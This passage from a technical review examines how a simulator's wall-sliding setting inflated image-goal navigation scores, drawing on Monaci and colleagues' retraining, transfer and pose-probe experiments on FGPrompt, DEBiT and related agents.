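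Pre-training also improved results. On the first map, PIG-Nav reached 38.0% success with a transformer that started from random weights and 69.3% with one pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Training the network to predict the goal's relative pose, among other quantities, helped further.

The drone agent of Nascivera and colleagues uses frozen features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model trained on images without labels. Cross-attention compares the features of the current view with those of the goal photograph, and the network trains on the correct relative pose and the drone's motion. The agent then imitates a teacher with access to the drone's exact position. Finally, it learns from reward, which raises success from 64.8% to 82.3%. An agent trained with reward alone from the start never got past the easiest level of training. However, controlling the drone was difficult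 in itself, and an agent with the pre-trained visual network but no imitation phase also stalled early, so this is not a clean test of whether reward can teach image comparison.

*G2WAM* (Gui, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps pose estimation separate from the network that chooses movements. It also uses frozen DINOv3 features, but a module trained on images of the same building estimates where the current view and the goal photograph were taken. Across four datasets, adding the estimated relative pose reduced the average error in predicted position after eight steps by 22%, and adding the exact pose reduced it by 45%. The system needs data from the building in advance, so it avoids much of the problem that an image-goal agent faces in an unfamiliar home.

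Not every recent system matches the images patch by patch. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (Chahe, Cai and Zhou, 2026) describes a network trained to predict how a robot's view would change under different sequences of movements. The system averages the features of each predicted view over the whole image and chooses the sequence whose average is most similar to the goal's. Averaging discards most information about where things are, but the system can still find a direction by comparing the predicted results of different movements. Local matching therefore seems most important for agents like FGPrompt and DEBiT, which choose an action directly from the two images.

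None of these four systems learns the comparison from reward alone. This is only weak evidence that reward cannot teach it, because three of them do not use reward at all and good pre-trained features are now easy to obtain. DEBiT's failure when trained from scratch is stronger evidence, because the same architecture worked well after pre-training. But DEBiT uses a large transformer, and a small convolutional network might be easier to train. FGPrompt's scores seemed to show this, but they came from a simulator that let agents slide along walls.

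## What happens to success when sliding is switched off

The 50-layer version of FGPrompt reached 92.3% success on Gibson from reward alone, and the best version of DEBiT, which relies on extensive pre-training, reached 94.0%. FGPrompt's agents could slide along walls and DEBiT's could not, so these similar scores don't show that pre-training adds little. Monaci and colleagues found the difference in the two projects' code and trained smaller versions of both agents with sliding on and with it off. Turning sliding off cut success from 83.6% to 31.7% for FGPrompt's nine-layer network, and from 90.5% to 81.7% for DEBiT.

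### Finding the setting in the code

The FGPrompt paper by Sun and colleagues never mentions sliding, so readers could learn about it only from the code. Monaci and colleagues checked the public code of six navigation projects. Five of them turn sliding off:

- DEBiT
- the late-fusion agent of Al-Halah and colleagues
- ZSON and PIRLNav, two agents that search for named objects
- GOAT-Bench, a test in which an agent has to reach a series of goals of different kinds

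FGPrompt was the exception. Its files leave the setting out, so Habitat's default applies and the agent slides.

The omission is hard to see because a tool called Hydra merges several files into one configuration for each experiment. In Al-Halah and colleagues' project, the main file refers to a second file, which contains the line that turns sliding off. FGPrompt's main experiment also uses two files, but neither has such a line. A reader would notice the problem only by knowing that the setting exists and what its default is, and the entry for `allow_sliding` in AI Habitat's documentation doesn't give the default.

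Searching FGPrompt's code for the sliding setting can give the wrong answer, because the project contains another configuration file that turns sliding off. Monaci and colleagues found nothing that uses this file. To check, they installed FGPrompt, ran it with the recommended commands and inspected the simulator's settings. Sliding was on in both training and testing.

FGPrompt's code is based on code by Al-Halah and colleagues, which turns sliding off, so the line that does this was lost at some point between the two projects. Nothing suggests that anyone removed it to raise the scores. Sun and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the finding.

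The original tests were unlikely to reveal that the agents relied on sliding. After training on Gibson, the mid-fusion version of FGPrompt succeeded in 77.6% of episodes in Matterport3D buildings and 76.1% in HM3D, another collection of scans. These are good results for unfamiliar buildings, but the tests used the same simulator and presumably the same collision rule.

### The same agents under both rules

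Monaci and colleagues trained each of eight designs twice, once with sliding on and once with it off, and tested each agent under the rule it had trained with. The training homes, reward, memory and number of steps were the same throughout. Training produces a series of saved versions of an agent, called checkpoints, and picking the one that does best in the test homes would inflate its score. The researchers therefore picked checkpoints using a separate set of Gibson homes, and used the 14 standard test homes only for the final scores:

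| Agent | Success, sliding on | Success, sliding off | SPL, sliding on | SPL, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, convolutional | 13.8% | 12.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| Late fusion, convolutional with space-to-depth | 12.5% | 13.2% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Late fusion, small vision transformer | 12.5% | 6.9% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Channel stacking, convolutional | 83.2% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 23.4% |
| Channel stacking, convolutional with space-to-depth (FGPrompt's network) | 83.6% | 31.7% | 42.1% | 18.7% |
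| Channel stacking, small vision transformer | 71.1% | 35.3% | 34.3% | 16.2% |
| DEBiT, trained from scratch | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DEBiT, pre-trained | 90.5% | 81.7% | 60.3% | 52.0% |

(One summary sentence in the paper labels the realistic setting "Sliding=True". The tables show that it should read "False".)

All three channel-stacking agents lost 36 to 52 percentage points of success when sliding was switched off. A standard vision transformer also lost half its success, so the drop is not specific to FGPrompt's unusual network.

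Without pre-training, agents scored high only if they could slide and also compared the two images early. The late-fusion agents could slide as freely as the others but failed in more than 86% of episodes. Switching sliding off hardly changed the success rates of the two convolutional late-fusion agents, but this doesn't show that late fusion is robust, because their success rates were already too low to fall much.

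Early comparison still helped with sliding off, though much less. Without space-to-depth, channel stacking beat late fusion by 69 points with sliding on and by 32 with it off. With space-to-depth, the advantage shrank from 71 points to 18.5. Channel stacking's sixfold lead over separate encoders in Sun and colleagues' tests would probably also shrink without sliding.

With sliding on, the channel-stacking agent did about equally well with or without space-to-depth. With sliding off, the version with space-to-depth did 13 points worse, and the researchers don't explain why. The study's most striking result, a fall in success from 83.6% to 31.7%, therefore comes from the design that lost most. Without space-to-depth, the same network's success fell from 83.2% to 44.6%.

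DEBiT never succeeded when it had to learn everything from reward, even with sliding on, which makes the task easier, because the network was too large to train this way. With pre-training, it got the best score in the table and lost only 8.8 points when sliding was off. Pre-trained DEBiT led FGPrompt's network by 7 points with sliding on and by 50 with it off.

It is less clear what protected DEBiT. Besides being pre-trained, it is much larger than the channel-stacking agents, compares images by cross-attention and has a second encoder for the current view. A channel-stacking agent with comparable pre-training would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark does not include one.

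With sliding off, SPL fell mainly because agents reached fewer goals, rather than because they took longer routes. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average path efficiency in successful episodes, where 1 would mean that every path was the shortest possible. With sliding off, this fell from 0.53 to 0.52 for channel stacking without space-to-depth and from 0.67 to 0.64 for DEBiT. The comparison is imperfect, since the episodes that agents still completed with sliding off may have been the easier ones.

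### A harder task or a less capable agent

Turning sliding off makes navigation harder, so success should drop somewhat even for an agent that has learned the task equally well. DEBiT gives a rough idea of how large that drop might be. Its comparison encoder was pre-trained and frozen, so it was identical with sliding on or off, and only the rest of the agent had to handle the change. Without sliding, DEBiT's failure rate roughly doubled, from 9.5% to 18.3%.

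If the failure rates of the two convolutional channel-stacking agents had grown in the same proportion, they would have risen from about 17% to about 32%. Instead, they rose to 55% without space-to-depth and 68% with it, which suggests that these agents also learned less when sliding was off. The estimate is crude because DEBiT's better features may also have helped it learn to recover from collisions.

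Monaci and colleagues found that the agent with FGPrompt's network, when trained with sliding off, ended most episodes by stopping too early, more than 1 m from the goal. This also suggests that the agent had trouble locating the goal, since an agent that could locate it but kept getting stuck would have run out of steps instead.

This agent had never been able to slide, so its low score reflects how little it learned from reward under the stricter rule rather than a habit of sliding. More of the same training would probably not have helped much, since the researchers report that every design converged within 500 million steps. They did not try adapting the training to the harder task, for instance by changing the reward.

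### How reliable the figures are

The study reports a single score for each agent, without error bars or any mention of repeated training runs. Chance affects such a score through both the choice of test episodes and the training run itself.

The first effect is small. The researchers' analysis of failures used 994 test episodes. If the benchmark used the same number, the margin of error from the choice of episodes is about 3 percentage points either way. The true margin is probably somewhat larger, because the episodes come from only 14 homes and are not fully independent.

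It is harder to judge how much success varies between training runs. Sun and colleagues trained FGPrompt with three random seeds, which set the random choices made during training, and reported variances below 0.0001. If they measured success on a scale from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But those agents could slide. With sliding off, the result of a run may depend more on whether the agent happens to discover early how to get away from a wall.

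The closest thing to a repeated run in Monaci and colleagues' study is a second version of DEBiT with a different memory. It scored 90.8% with sliding on and 83.7% with it off, both within about two points of the first version. Differences this small could not explain the drops of 36 to 52 points in the channel-stacking agents, especially since all three designs show a drop that large. The 13-point gap between the two convolutional versions with sliding off is less certain, and repeated runs might narrow it.

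There is also a question of how far the result applies to FGPrompt as Sun and colleagues published it. Monaci and colleagues trained the same network, but changed much else:

- **Turns and time limit:** The published agent turned 30° at a time and had 500 steps. The retrained one turned 10° at a time and had 1,000.
- **Images:** The published agent received images 128 pixels wide, compared with 112 pixels for the retrained one.
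- **Reward:** Sun and colleagues used Al-Halah and colleagues' reward, which also encourages the agent to face the same way as the goal photograph. The retrained agent's reward ignored its heading.
- **Episodes:** The two studies used different sets of starting points and goals.

Even with sliding on, the retrained agent scored 83.6% success and 42.1% SPL, compared with 90.4% and 66.5% in the original paper. Without sliding, the published agent's success might fall less than the retrained agent's, because a single 30° turn often frees it from a wall, or it might fall more, because the published agent has half as many steps to recover. The simplest way to find out would be to run FGPrompt's own code with only the sliding setting changed. Monaci and colleagues ran that code to check the setting but report no scores from it.

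The benchmark therefore gives strong evidence that sliding accounts for much of the success of small networks trained by reward alone. It does not show how many of its published 90.4 points FGPrompt would lose with sliding switched off.

### Comparing published scores

Other differences between studies can matter almost as much as sliding. Al-Halah and colleagues' late-fusion agent reached 29.2% on Gibson with sliding off. Monaci and colleagues trained the same kind of network, also with sliding off, and got 13.2%. The two studies used different rewards, turning angles and test episodes. Measuring how much sliding contributes therefore takes an experiment in which everything else stays the same, rather than a comparison of scores from different studies.

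Papers nevertheless list scores obtained with and without sliding in the same table. *RSRNav* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that calculates how similar each part of the current view is to parts of the goal photograph and passes those similarities to its policy. Without pre-training, the agent reached 91.1% success on Gibson. The paper doesn't state whether sliding was on. Its main results table ranks the agent alongside FGPrompt, which could slide, and both ZSON and the agent of Al-Halah and colleagues, which could not. The table also includes OVRL-V2, which was not among the six projects in the code audit.

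*Think before Go*, the 2026 paper in which Li and colleagues reported 94.0%, doesn't state the setting either, and also ranks its agent alongside FGPrompt. That agent adds a vision-language model, which can interpret images and write text, to suggest the next short stage of the route. The conditions behind these scores were:

| Agent | Turn | Step limit | Sliding | Success on Gibson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
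| FGPrompt, nine layers, from Sun and colleagues | 30° | 500 | Not stated; on in the code | 90.4% |
| RSRNav, from Qin and colleagues | 30° | 500 | Not stated | 91.1% |
| *Think before Go*, from Li and colleagues | 30° | 500 | Not stated | 94.0% |
| FGPrompt's network, retrained by Monaci and colleagues | 10° | 1,000 | On | 83.6% |
| The same network | 10° | 1,000 | Off | 31.7% |
| DEBiT, retrained by Monaci and colleagues | 10° | 1,000 | On | 90.5% |
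| The same agent | 10° | 1,000 | Off | 81.7% |

The first three agents have the same turning angle and step limit, and all three papers use the same Gibson episodes. If all three agents could slide, their scores are reasonably comparable with one another, but not with those of agents that stop at walls. If the two newer agents could not slide, their results are more impressive than they look, because they beat FGPrompt under a harder rule. The margins are small either way. Li and colleagues' agent leads FGPrompt by 3.6 points, while switching sliding off lowered even pre-trained DEBiT's score by 7 to 9 points.

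Failing to report whether sliding was on matters more when the claimed improvement is large. Qin and colleagues describe their agent, RSRNav, as three times as successful as Al-Halah and colleagues' agent, which could not slide. If RSRNav could slide, part of that improvement comes from the simulator.

Comparisons within a single study are safer. After 100 million training steps, Qin and colleagues' own late-fusion agent reached 16.2%, a version that compared every part of one image with every part of the other reached 79.4%, and the final design reached 86.2%. These agents presumably shared one collision rule, so a difference in rules can't explain the ranking. The shared rule could still affect the size of the gains, as it did for channel stacking in Monaci and colleagues' benchmark.

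Papers could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating the sliding setting and reporting how often agents hit things. *RoamFlow* (2026), which trains an image-goal agent to follow a ready-made map of linked locations, reports success, SPL and a collision rate, defined as the share of episodes with at least one collision. This rate is useful, but an agent that brushes one door frame counts the same as one that scrapes along every wall. The share of forward steps that end in a collision would distinguish the two.

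## Which abilities carry over when sliding is removed

An agent with FGPrompt's network succeeded in 83.6% of episodes when trained with sliding on, while another with the same network succeeded in 31.7% when trained with it off. When Monaci and colleagues turned sliding off for the first agent after training, it still succeeded in 54.6% of episodes. The drop of 29 percentage points suggests that it had come to depend on sliding. But it still did much better than the agent trained without sliding, so it had learned something from training with sliding that the other agent never learned.

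### Moving the whole agent or only a part

To find out where in the network this knowledge lies, the researchers copied weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from the agent trained with sliding on. They copied the visual encoder, the action part or both, and gave any remaining part random weights. They then either froze the copied weights or fine-tuned them with sliding off. All the final tests had sliding off too:

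| Copied from the agent trained with sliding on | Training with sliding off | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | Whole agent from scratch | 31.7% | 18.7% |
| Whole agent | None | 54.6% | 27.5% |
| Whole agent | Whole agent fine-tuned | 65.7% | 34.1% |
| Visual encoder | Action part from scratch, encoder frozen | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Visual encoder | Action part from scratch, encoder fine-tuned | 38.5% | 20.3% |
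| Action part | Encoder from scratch, action part frozen | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Action part | Encoder from scratch, action part fine-tuned | 6.1% | 4.8% |

Copying the whole agent worked best. After 100 million steps of fine-tuning, it succeeded more than twice as often as the baseline.

The encoder alone helped much less. It beat the baseline by 7 points when fine-tuned, but did worse than training from scratch when frozen. One possible reason is that this agent's single encoder must provide information about both obstacles and the goal. Training with sliding on does little to teach the encoder to detect a wall just ahead, and it can learn this later only if it is fine-tuned.

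The action part learned something that is still useful under the strict rule, although the scores for the action part alone seem to suggest otherwise. In two other rows of the table, which use the same frozen encoder, the agent succeeded in 54.6% of episodes with its original action part and in 26.4% with one trained from scratch without sliding. The original was 28 points better even though, in training, walls had stopped it completely only in almost head-on collisions.

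The action part probably fails on its own because it can only use features from the encoder it trained with. This encoder outputs 128 numbers, whose meanings aren't fixed before training. *R3L* (2024), a study of agents built from interchangeable parts, found that agents trained with different random seeds or settings develop different internal representations, so joining one agent's encoder to another's controller doesn't work. A follow-up, *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025), first translated the encoder's features into a form the controller could use. In one simulated lunar-landing test, this raised the average score from −413 to 19, though agents trained as a whole still did much better.

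In the experiment by Monaci and colleagues, the new encoder could at least adapt to the old action part during training. But it had to learn from the rewards earned by an action part that was receiving meaningless features, which the researchers describe as very hard. The 0% score therefore shows how closely the two parts depend on each other, but it is weak evidence of what the action part had learned.

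### How much each agent depends on sliding

Monaci and colleagues also removed sliding from a DEBiT agent that had trained with it. Because its pre-trained comparison encoder stayed frozen, only the rest of the agent had learned under the lenient rule:

| Agent | Trained and tested with sliding on | Same agent tested with sliding off | Share of success kept | After fine-tuning with sliding off | Trained with sliding off from the start |
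|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel stacking with space-to-depth | 83.6% | 54.6% | 65% | 65.7% | 31.7% |
| DEBiT, pre-trained | 90.5% | 59.5% | 66% | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The two agents kept almost the same share of their success without sliding, so they depended on it to a similar degree. Pre-training did not stop DEBiT from learning to rely on sliding. The close match is partly luck, since each figure comes from a single agent. DEBiT kept less of its SPL than channel stacking did (59% against 65%) because its successful routes also became less direct.

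The agents differ in how well they learn without sliding. DEBiT did best when it trained without sliding from the start, while the channel-stacking agent did worst. This is why, when sliding was removed only at test time, DEBiT scored 22 points lower than the version of it trained without sliding, while the channel-stacking agent scored 23 points higher than its equivalent.

DEBiT lost 31 points when sliding was removed. The DEBiT agent trained without sliding scored 8.8 points less than the agent that could slide, so roughly 9 of the 31 points reflect how much harder the task is, even for an agent that has had time to adapt. The other 22 or so come from behaviour that suited sliding, and fine-tuning recovered 20 of them.

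The same division doesn't work for channel stacking, because its strictly trained agent is so weak, but failure rates give another rough comparison. The channel-stacking agent and DEBiT both failed about 2.1 times as often after fine-tuning without sliding as they had with sliding on. The channel-stacking agent's failure rate rose from 16.4% to 34.3% of episodes, and DEBiT's rose from 9.5% to 20.4%. The channel-stacking agent trained without sliding from the start failed in 68.3% of episodes, about twice as often as the fine-tuned one.

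### Stuck agents and agents that stop too early

The agents also failed in different ways. Monaci and colleagues sorted each agent's 994 test episodes, all run with sliding off, into successes, early stops more than 1 m from the goal, and time-outs after 1,000 steps.

Early stops ended more than half of the episodes of the channel-stacking agent trained without sliding and account for at least 73% of its failures. The agent trained with sliding mostly timed out instead, usually far from the goal and stuck against an obstacle, probably because it had learned to slide past obstacles and no longer could. DEBiT failed in much the same way when trained with sliding and tested without it.

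An agent that picks its actions at random from a set of probabilities should eventually turn away from a wall by chance, but it can stay stuck for a long time first. For example, an agent might face a long wall at 30° and keep choosing to move forward 95% of the time, turn left 2.5% of the time and turn right 2.5% of the time. Left and right turns partly cancel out, so it needs 45 turns on average to face along the wall in one direction or the other, which takes 900 steps at that rate. A lucky agent gets free much sooner, but a single wall can easily use up most of an episode.

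Agents that follow written directions can lose much of their success just by getting stuck. The agent in *ETPNav* (2023) has a planner that picks the next point on the route and a simple controller that turns and walks there. With sliding off, it succeeded in 22.6% of episodes. Adding an escape routine, which tries a forward step in several directions whenever the agent is stuck, raised success to 54.8%, almost as high as the 55.0% it reached when the simulator transported it along the route instead. With an ideal planner, the routine raised success from 35.9% to 88.9%.

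Pham and colleagues used an add-on that blocks risky forward steps and turns the agent away. It regained 6.9 to 29.3 points for other agents of this kind without retraining them. Adding such a routine to an image-goal agent trained with sliding would show how many of its 29 lost points come only from being unable to free itself when stuck. If the routine recovered most of them, the agent's ability to find the goal would have largely survived the removal of sliding.

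### Why an agent may learn less without sliding

Monaci and colleagues suggest that agents trained without sliding are undertrained. An agent that keeps getting stuck rarely completes the last few metres to a goal, where its view overlaps with the goal photograph and comparing the two would help it most. The encoder therefore gets little training in comparing images, and the action part gets little training in using the comparison to approach the goal and stop. The researchers confirmed that the policy keeps getting stuck, but the rest of the explanation is conjecture.

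An agent that often gets stuck and can't recognise the goal may earn more reward by stopping early. Stopping in the wrong place carries no extra penalty, while 100 further steps reduce the reward by 1 point. Leaving aside any reward for getting closer, those steps are worth taking only if they raise the chance of the 10-point success bonus by at least 10 percentage points. Early stops therefore don't rule out that an agent was getting stuck, even though a stuck agent might be expected to run out of time.

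Harsh collision rules have produced a similar result elsewhere. *IMAGINE* (2026), a study of teams of agents exploring simulated buildings, ended an episode as soon as an agent hit something. The rule was meant to encourage the agents to avoid collisions, but they learned to stay still instead.

DEBiT provides a partial test of the undertraining explanation. If the main problem is that agents get too little practice at comparing images, an agent that already has this ability should learn well without sliding, and DEBiT did. Starting with sliding on didn't help it. It reached 79.6% after fine-tuning and 81.7% when it never trained with sliding, a difference that chance could explain. Monaci and colleagues conclude that what the action part learns from sliding is closely tied to improving the encoder. The benefit disappears when the encoder is already good and stays frozen.

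DEBiT also shows that the part of an agent that chooses actions can learn to deal with walls when sliding is disabled. But part of DEBiT's advantage may come from its second encoder, which can learn to detect obstacles, rather than from its ability to locate the goal.

One result in the transfer experiments fits the explanation poorly. If poor image comparison holds an agent back, an encoder from the agent trained with sliding should help a lot. Probes suggest that this encoder is better at estimating where the goal camera was, yet a new action part trained on top of it reached only 26.4% when the encoder was frozen and 38.5% when it could adapt. The encoder might lack information about obstacles, as suggested above, or its image comparison might still be too poor to make up for the time the agent spends stuck. In either case, a better-trained encoder alone is not enough to make training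 without sliding work.

A more direct test would leave sliding off and start many training episodes a few metres from the goal, so that the agent could practise the final approach often without sliding. If undertraining explains the gap between 31.7% and 65.7%, this should close much of it. If it made little difference, the benefit of sliding would have to come from something else, such as more varied experience of the building.

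### Extra training and the choice of network

Longer training can't explain the main result, because the agent that Monaci and colleagues tested without fine-tuning beat the baseline by 23 points after the same 500 million steps. Fine-tuning added 100 million steps, which could explain some of the further rise from 54.6% to 65.7%. However, the baseline had already converged, so another 100 million steps would probably have done little for it.

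Training length could have the opposite effect in the experiments that copied only one part of the agent. If the new parts trained for 100 million steps, like the fine-tuned agent, they had only a fifth of the baseline's training, which would partly explain their low scores. The 7-point gain from the fine-tuned encoder would then be more impressive, and the failure of the action part less conclusive.

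The choice of network is a more serious limitation. The researchers ran their channel-stacking transfers on the version with space-to-depth, the design that lost the most without sliding. Plain channel stacking, which never trained with sliding, reached 44.6% under the strict rule. The whole transferred agent beats that, with 54.6% unchanged and 65.7% after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned encoder with a new action part reaches only 38.5%, about 6 points below plain channel stacking.

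The gain from the encoder alone is therefore the weakest of the positive results. The choice of test episodes alone gives a margin of error of about 4 points on the difference from the baseline. A few repeated runs might confirm or eliminate the 7-point gain, but they are much less likely to eliminate the gains of 23 and 34 points from copying the whole agent. Plain channel stacking, which learns more without sliding, might gain less from practising with sliding first.

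### Sliding as an easier first stage of training

Sliding seems to be both a shortcut and an easier first stage of training. With sliding, the agent reaches goals more often and learns from those successes, but it has to unlearn some of its habits around walls once sliding is removed. Others have deliberately trained agents in an easier setting first.

An, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition (CVPR 2022)*, trained an earlier version of ETPNav's system with sliding on "to avoid getting stuck and gain more experience", although the competition forbade sliding. With an escape routine in the final test, their agent succeeded in 48.6% of episodes, compared with 45.0% for an agent trained without sliding and tested with the same routine. Removing the escape routine made a much larger difference, lowering the success rate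 of the agent trained with sliding to 20.9%.

Sliding in training improved An and colleagues' planner by only 3.6 points, compared with 23 points in the image-goal experiment. The undertraining explanation could account for this difference. The planner had extensive pre-training and then learned from examples of correct choices rather than from reward, so it could learn what to do near a goal without first having to find its way there. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

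Some robotics researchers go further and let the robot pass through obstacles. In *Robot Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained simulated four-legged robots to climb, leap, crawl and squeeze through gaps. In the first stage, the robots could pass through obstacles but lost reward according to how much of their bodies entered them and how deeply. This was meant to keep the robots from getting stuck near obstacles before they had learned to get past them. In the second stage, the obstacles were solid.

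The easy stage mattered most for the hardest skills. Robots trained without it never succeeded at climbing or leaping, while those trained with it reached 95% success at climbing and 82% at leaping. Crawling improved only from 93% to 100%, because the robots could learn it reasonably well with solid obstacles from the start. Similarly, practice under lenient rules helped the channel-stacking image-goal agent, which learned little under the strict rule, but not the other agent, DEBiT, which already learned well.

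Zhuang and colleagues also had to guard against a shortcut in their first stage. If the penalty were fixed for every moment spent inside an obstacle, the robot could reduce the total by sprinting through. They therefore multiplied the penalty by the robot's forward speed, so that going faster no longer reduced the total.

*Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested leniency toward collisions with an equal number of training steps for each method, which answers the objection about extra training in a related task. The robots had a laser scanner and knew the position of the goal. The researchers compared the usual method, in which every collision ends the training episode, with ending the episode only at the second collision while still deducting 10 points for each one. In the tests, any collision counted as a failure.

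Averaged over ten training runs, the more lenient method raised success in an unfamiliar environment from 74% to 80%. It also reached each of three success levels, 50%, 70% and 80%, in at least 36.7% fewer steps. The robots got more practice in the narrow passages where they tended to crash, and later passed through them with fewer collisions. With 50 collisions allowed per episode, however, the robots did worse than under the usual method throughout training. The researchers think that a robot stuck against an obstacle produced many near-identical failures, which displaced more useful experience in its training data.

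Unlike in image-goal navigation, the robot in this setting knows where the goal is, so it doesn't have to learn to compare images. The result supports the idea that mild collision rules can speed up learning, but not the claim that they improve an agent's visual encoder.

Wang and colleagues and Zhuang and colleagues penalized contact even in the lenient stage. The reward in the image-goal experiments included no such penalty, so the agents that practised with sliding also learned to rely on walls. A small penalty for each collision might have kept most of the benefit of sliding while discouraging that reliance. Another option is to tighten the collision rule gradually. *SEA-Nav* (2026), a training method for four-legged robots, usually lets an episode continue after a collision early in training, then ends episodes more often as the robot gets better at reaching its goals. An image-goal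 agent could similarly train with sliding on in most early episodes and in progressively fewer later ones, so that it learns to turn away from walls before it has practised sliding for 500 million steps.

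## Testing whether the agent knows where the goal is

Monaci and colleagues probed their agents' visual encoders to find out how much the agents had learned about the goal's position. With FGPrompt's network, the probe predicted the goal camera's relative pose more accurately from the encoder trained with sliding on than from the one trained with it off, though both were much less accurate than DEBiT's pre-trained encoder. The researchers also report that agents with more accurate encoders navigate better, but the relationship is loose. Two encoders with almost the same pose accuracy belonged to agents that succeeded in 83.2% and 12.5% of episodes.

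### How the probe works

Monaci and colleagues froze each encoder so that it could learn nothing new, then attached a small untrained network, or head. The head takes the encoder's features for a current view and a goal photograph, and predicts the goal camera's position and rotation relative to the current camera. It also predicts visibility, the share of the goal photograph's patches that appear in the current view.

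The training images came from three collections of scanned buildings, Gibson, Matterport3D and HM3D. The researchers picked random pairs of points in a building and found the shortest path between each pair. They took 10 views along each path and paired each view with the one from the end point, which served as the goal photograph. This produced about 68 million image pairs, for which the simulator supplied the correct answers. The researchers scored the heads on buildings kept out of training.

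Each head learned by minimising the loss that Bono and colleagues used to pre-train DEBiT, which counts errors in position and rotation only when enough of the goal photograph is visible in the agent's view. If the photograph shows a different room, the two images share nothing from which to calculate a pose, and penalising errors would only teach the head to guess from typical floor plans. Bono and colleagues set the visibility threshold at 0.2, or about 10 of the photograph's 49 patches. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4 changed their encoder's pose accuracy by no more than about 3 percentage points, so the exact value matters little.

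A predicted pose counts as correct under the strict limits if it is within 1 m and 10° of the true pose, and under the looser limits if it is within 2 m and 20°. The strict limits are close to what the agent needs, since it has to stop within 1 m of the goal and turns 10° at a time. Both pose scores include only pairs above the visibility threshold. A third score is the share of all pairs for which the predicted visibility is within 0.05 of the correct value.

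### What the encoders reveal

The table shows the probe scores beside each agent's success rate, measured under the collision rule of its last training stage:

| Encoder | Sliding in training | Within 1 m and 10° | Within 2 m and 20° | Visibility | Success of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | On | 7.6% | 26.0% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| Late fusion with space-to-depth | On | 9.0% | 29.6% | 16.1% | 12.5% |
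| Channel stacking | On | 11.4% | 29.3% | 13.7% | 83.2% |
| Channel stacking with space-to-depth | On | 18.4% | 41.6% | 20.8% | 83.6% |
| Late fusion | Off | 7.8% | 26.8% | 13.2% | 12.8% |
| Late fusion with space-to-depth | Off | 8.7% | 28.5% | 16.1% | 13.2% |
| Channel stacking | Off | 9.8% | 26.9% | 13.8% | 44.6% |
| Channel stacking with space-to-depth | Off | 12.5% | 31.9% | 19.2% | 31.7% |
| Transfer: whole agent fine-tuned | On, then off | 18.2% | 41.4% | 21.1% | 65.7% |
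| Transfer: encoder fine-tuned, new action part | On, then off | 18.6% | 41.6% | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| Transfer: new encoder, old action part fine-tuned | Off | 7.2% | 26.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Transfer: new encoder, old action part frozen | Off | 5.8% | 22.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| DEBiT, pre-trained | Not used for the encoder | 92.1% | 96.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% on, 81.7% off |

The agent with a new encoder and a frozen action part never reached a goal, so its encoder probably learned little of use. Even so, the head got 22.9% of poses right within the looser limits, possibly without comparing the images. Every pair of views lies on a walkable path, so the goal will often be a few metres away across open floor, and features that only show where the floor is could improve the head's guesses. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a probe for grammatical category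 may only be recognising individual words.

This agent's scores, 5.8% and 22.9%, can therefore serve as a rough floor. Within the looser limits, the channel-stacking encoder with space-to-depth scored 18.7 points above this floor when trained with sliding and 9 points above it when trained without. Within the strict limits, it scored 12.6 and 6.7 points above the floor, respectively. By either measure, the encoder learned about twice as much about relative pose when trained with sliding. It kept nearly all of this when the researchers fine-tuned the agent with sliding off.

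The head was still a poor pose estimator. Under the strict limits, it got more than four out of five poses wrong, compared with about one in twelve for DEBiT. The comparison favours DEBiT because its encoder had already trained on this task with correct answers. But DEBiT's result shows that images of 112 × 112 pixels contain enough information for accurate estimates, so the images are not the cause of low scores elsewhere.

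Monaci and colleagues also probed two encoders that had never been trained with navigation reward. DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, encoded the two images separately and scored 12.9% and 34.0%, slightly above FGPrompt's network trained without sliding. The part of DEBiT that processes each image before cross-attention scored 14.8% and 38.6%. After half a billion steps of navigation without sliding, pose was thus no easier to recover from FGPrompt's network than from a model that had never navigated.

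### Does better pose estimation mean better navigation?

Monaci and colleagues plotted pose accuracy against success and reported "a clear correlation". Several comparisons support this. Late fusion scored poorly on both measures and pre-trained DEBiT scored well. FGPrompt's network scored higher on both when trained with sliding on. The two transfer agents with new encoders had the lowest pose accuracy under the strict limits and the lowest success rates.

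The researchers do not give a correlation coefficient. Across the eight reward-trained encoders whose agents finished training without sliding, the correlation between the looser pose score and success is about 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But four of those eight come from the transfer experiments and inherited weights from the same agent. Across the other four, the correlation is about 0.1. Four encoders are too few to rule out a relationship, but most of the correlation across all eight depends on the transfer experiments.

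Some individual comparisons fit the claim badly. With sliding on, plain channel stacking and late fusion with space-to-depth had nearly identical pose scores within the looser limits, 29.3% and 29.6%, yet channel stacking succeeded in 83.2% of episodes and late fusion in 12.5%. Within the strict limits, channel stacking led by only 2.4 points. Late fusion had the higher visibility score, so visibility doesn't explain the difference either.

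The same mismatch between pose score and success appears with sliding off. Without space-to-depth, channel stacking scored 26.9% on pose and 44.6% on success, while late fusion scored 26.8% and 12.8%. Adding space-to-depth to channel stacking raised its pose score by 5 points but lowered success by 13.

Success also depends on much besides the encoder, so a perfect correlation between pose score and success was unlikely. In the transfer experiments, agents with the same sliding-trained encoder, which had a pose score of 41.6%, had success rates of 83.6%, 54.6% and 26.4%, depending on the collision rule and the action part.

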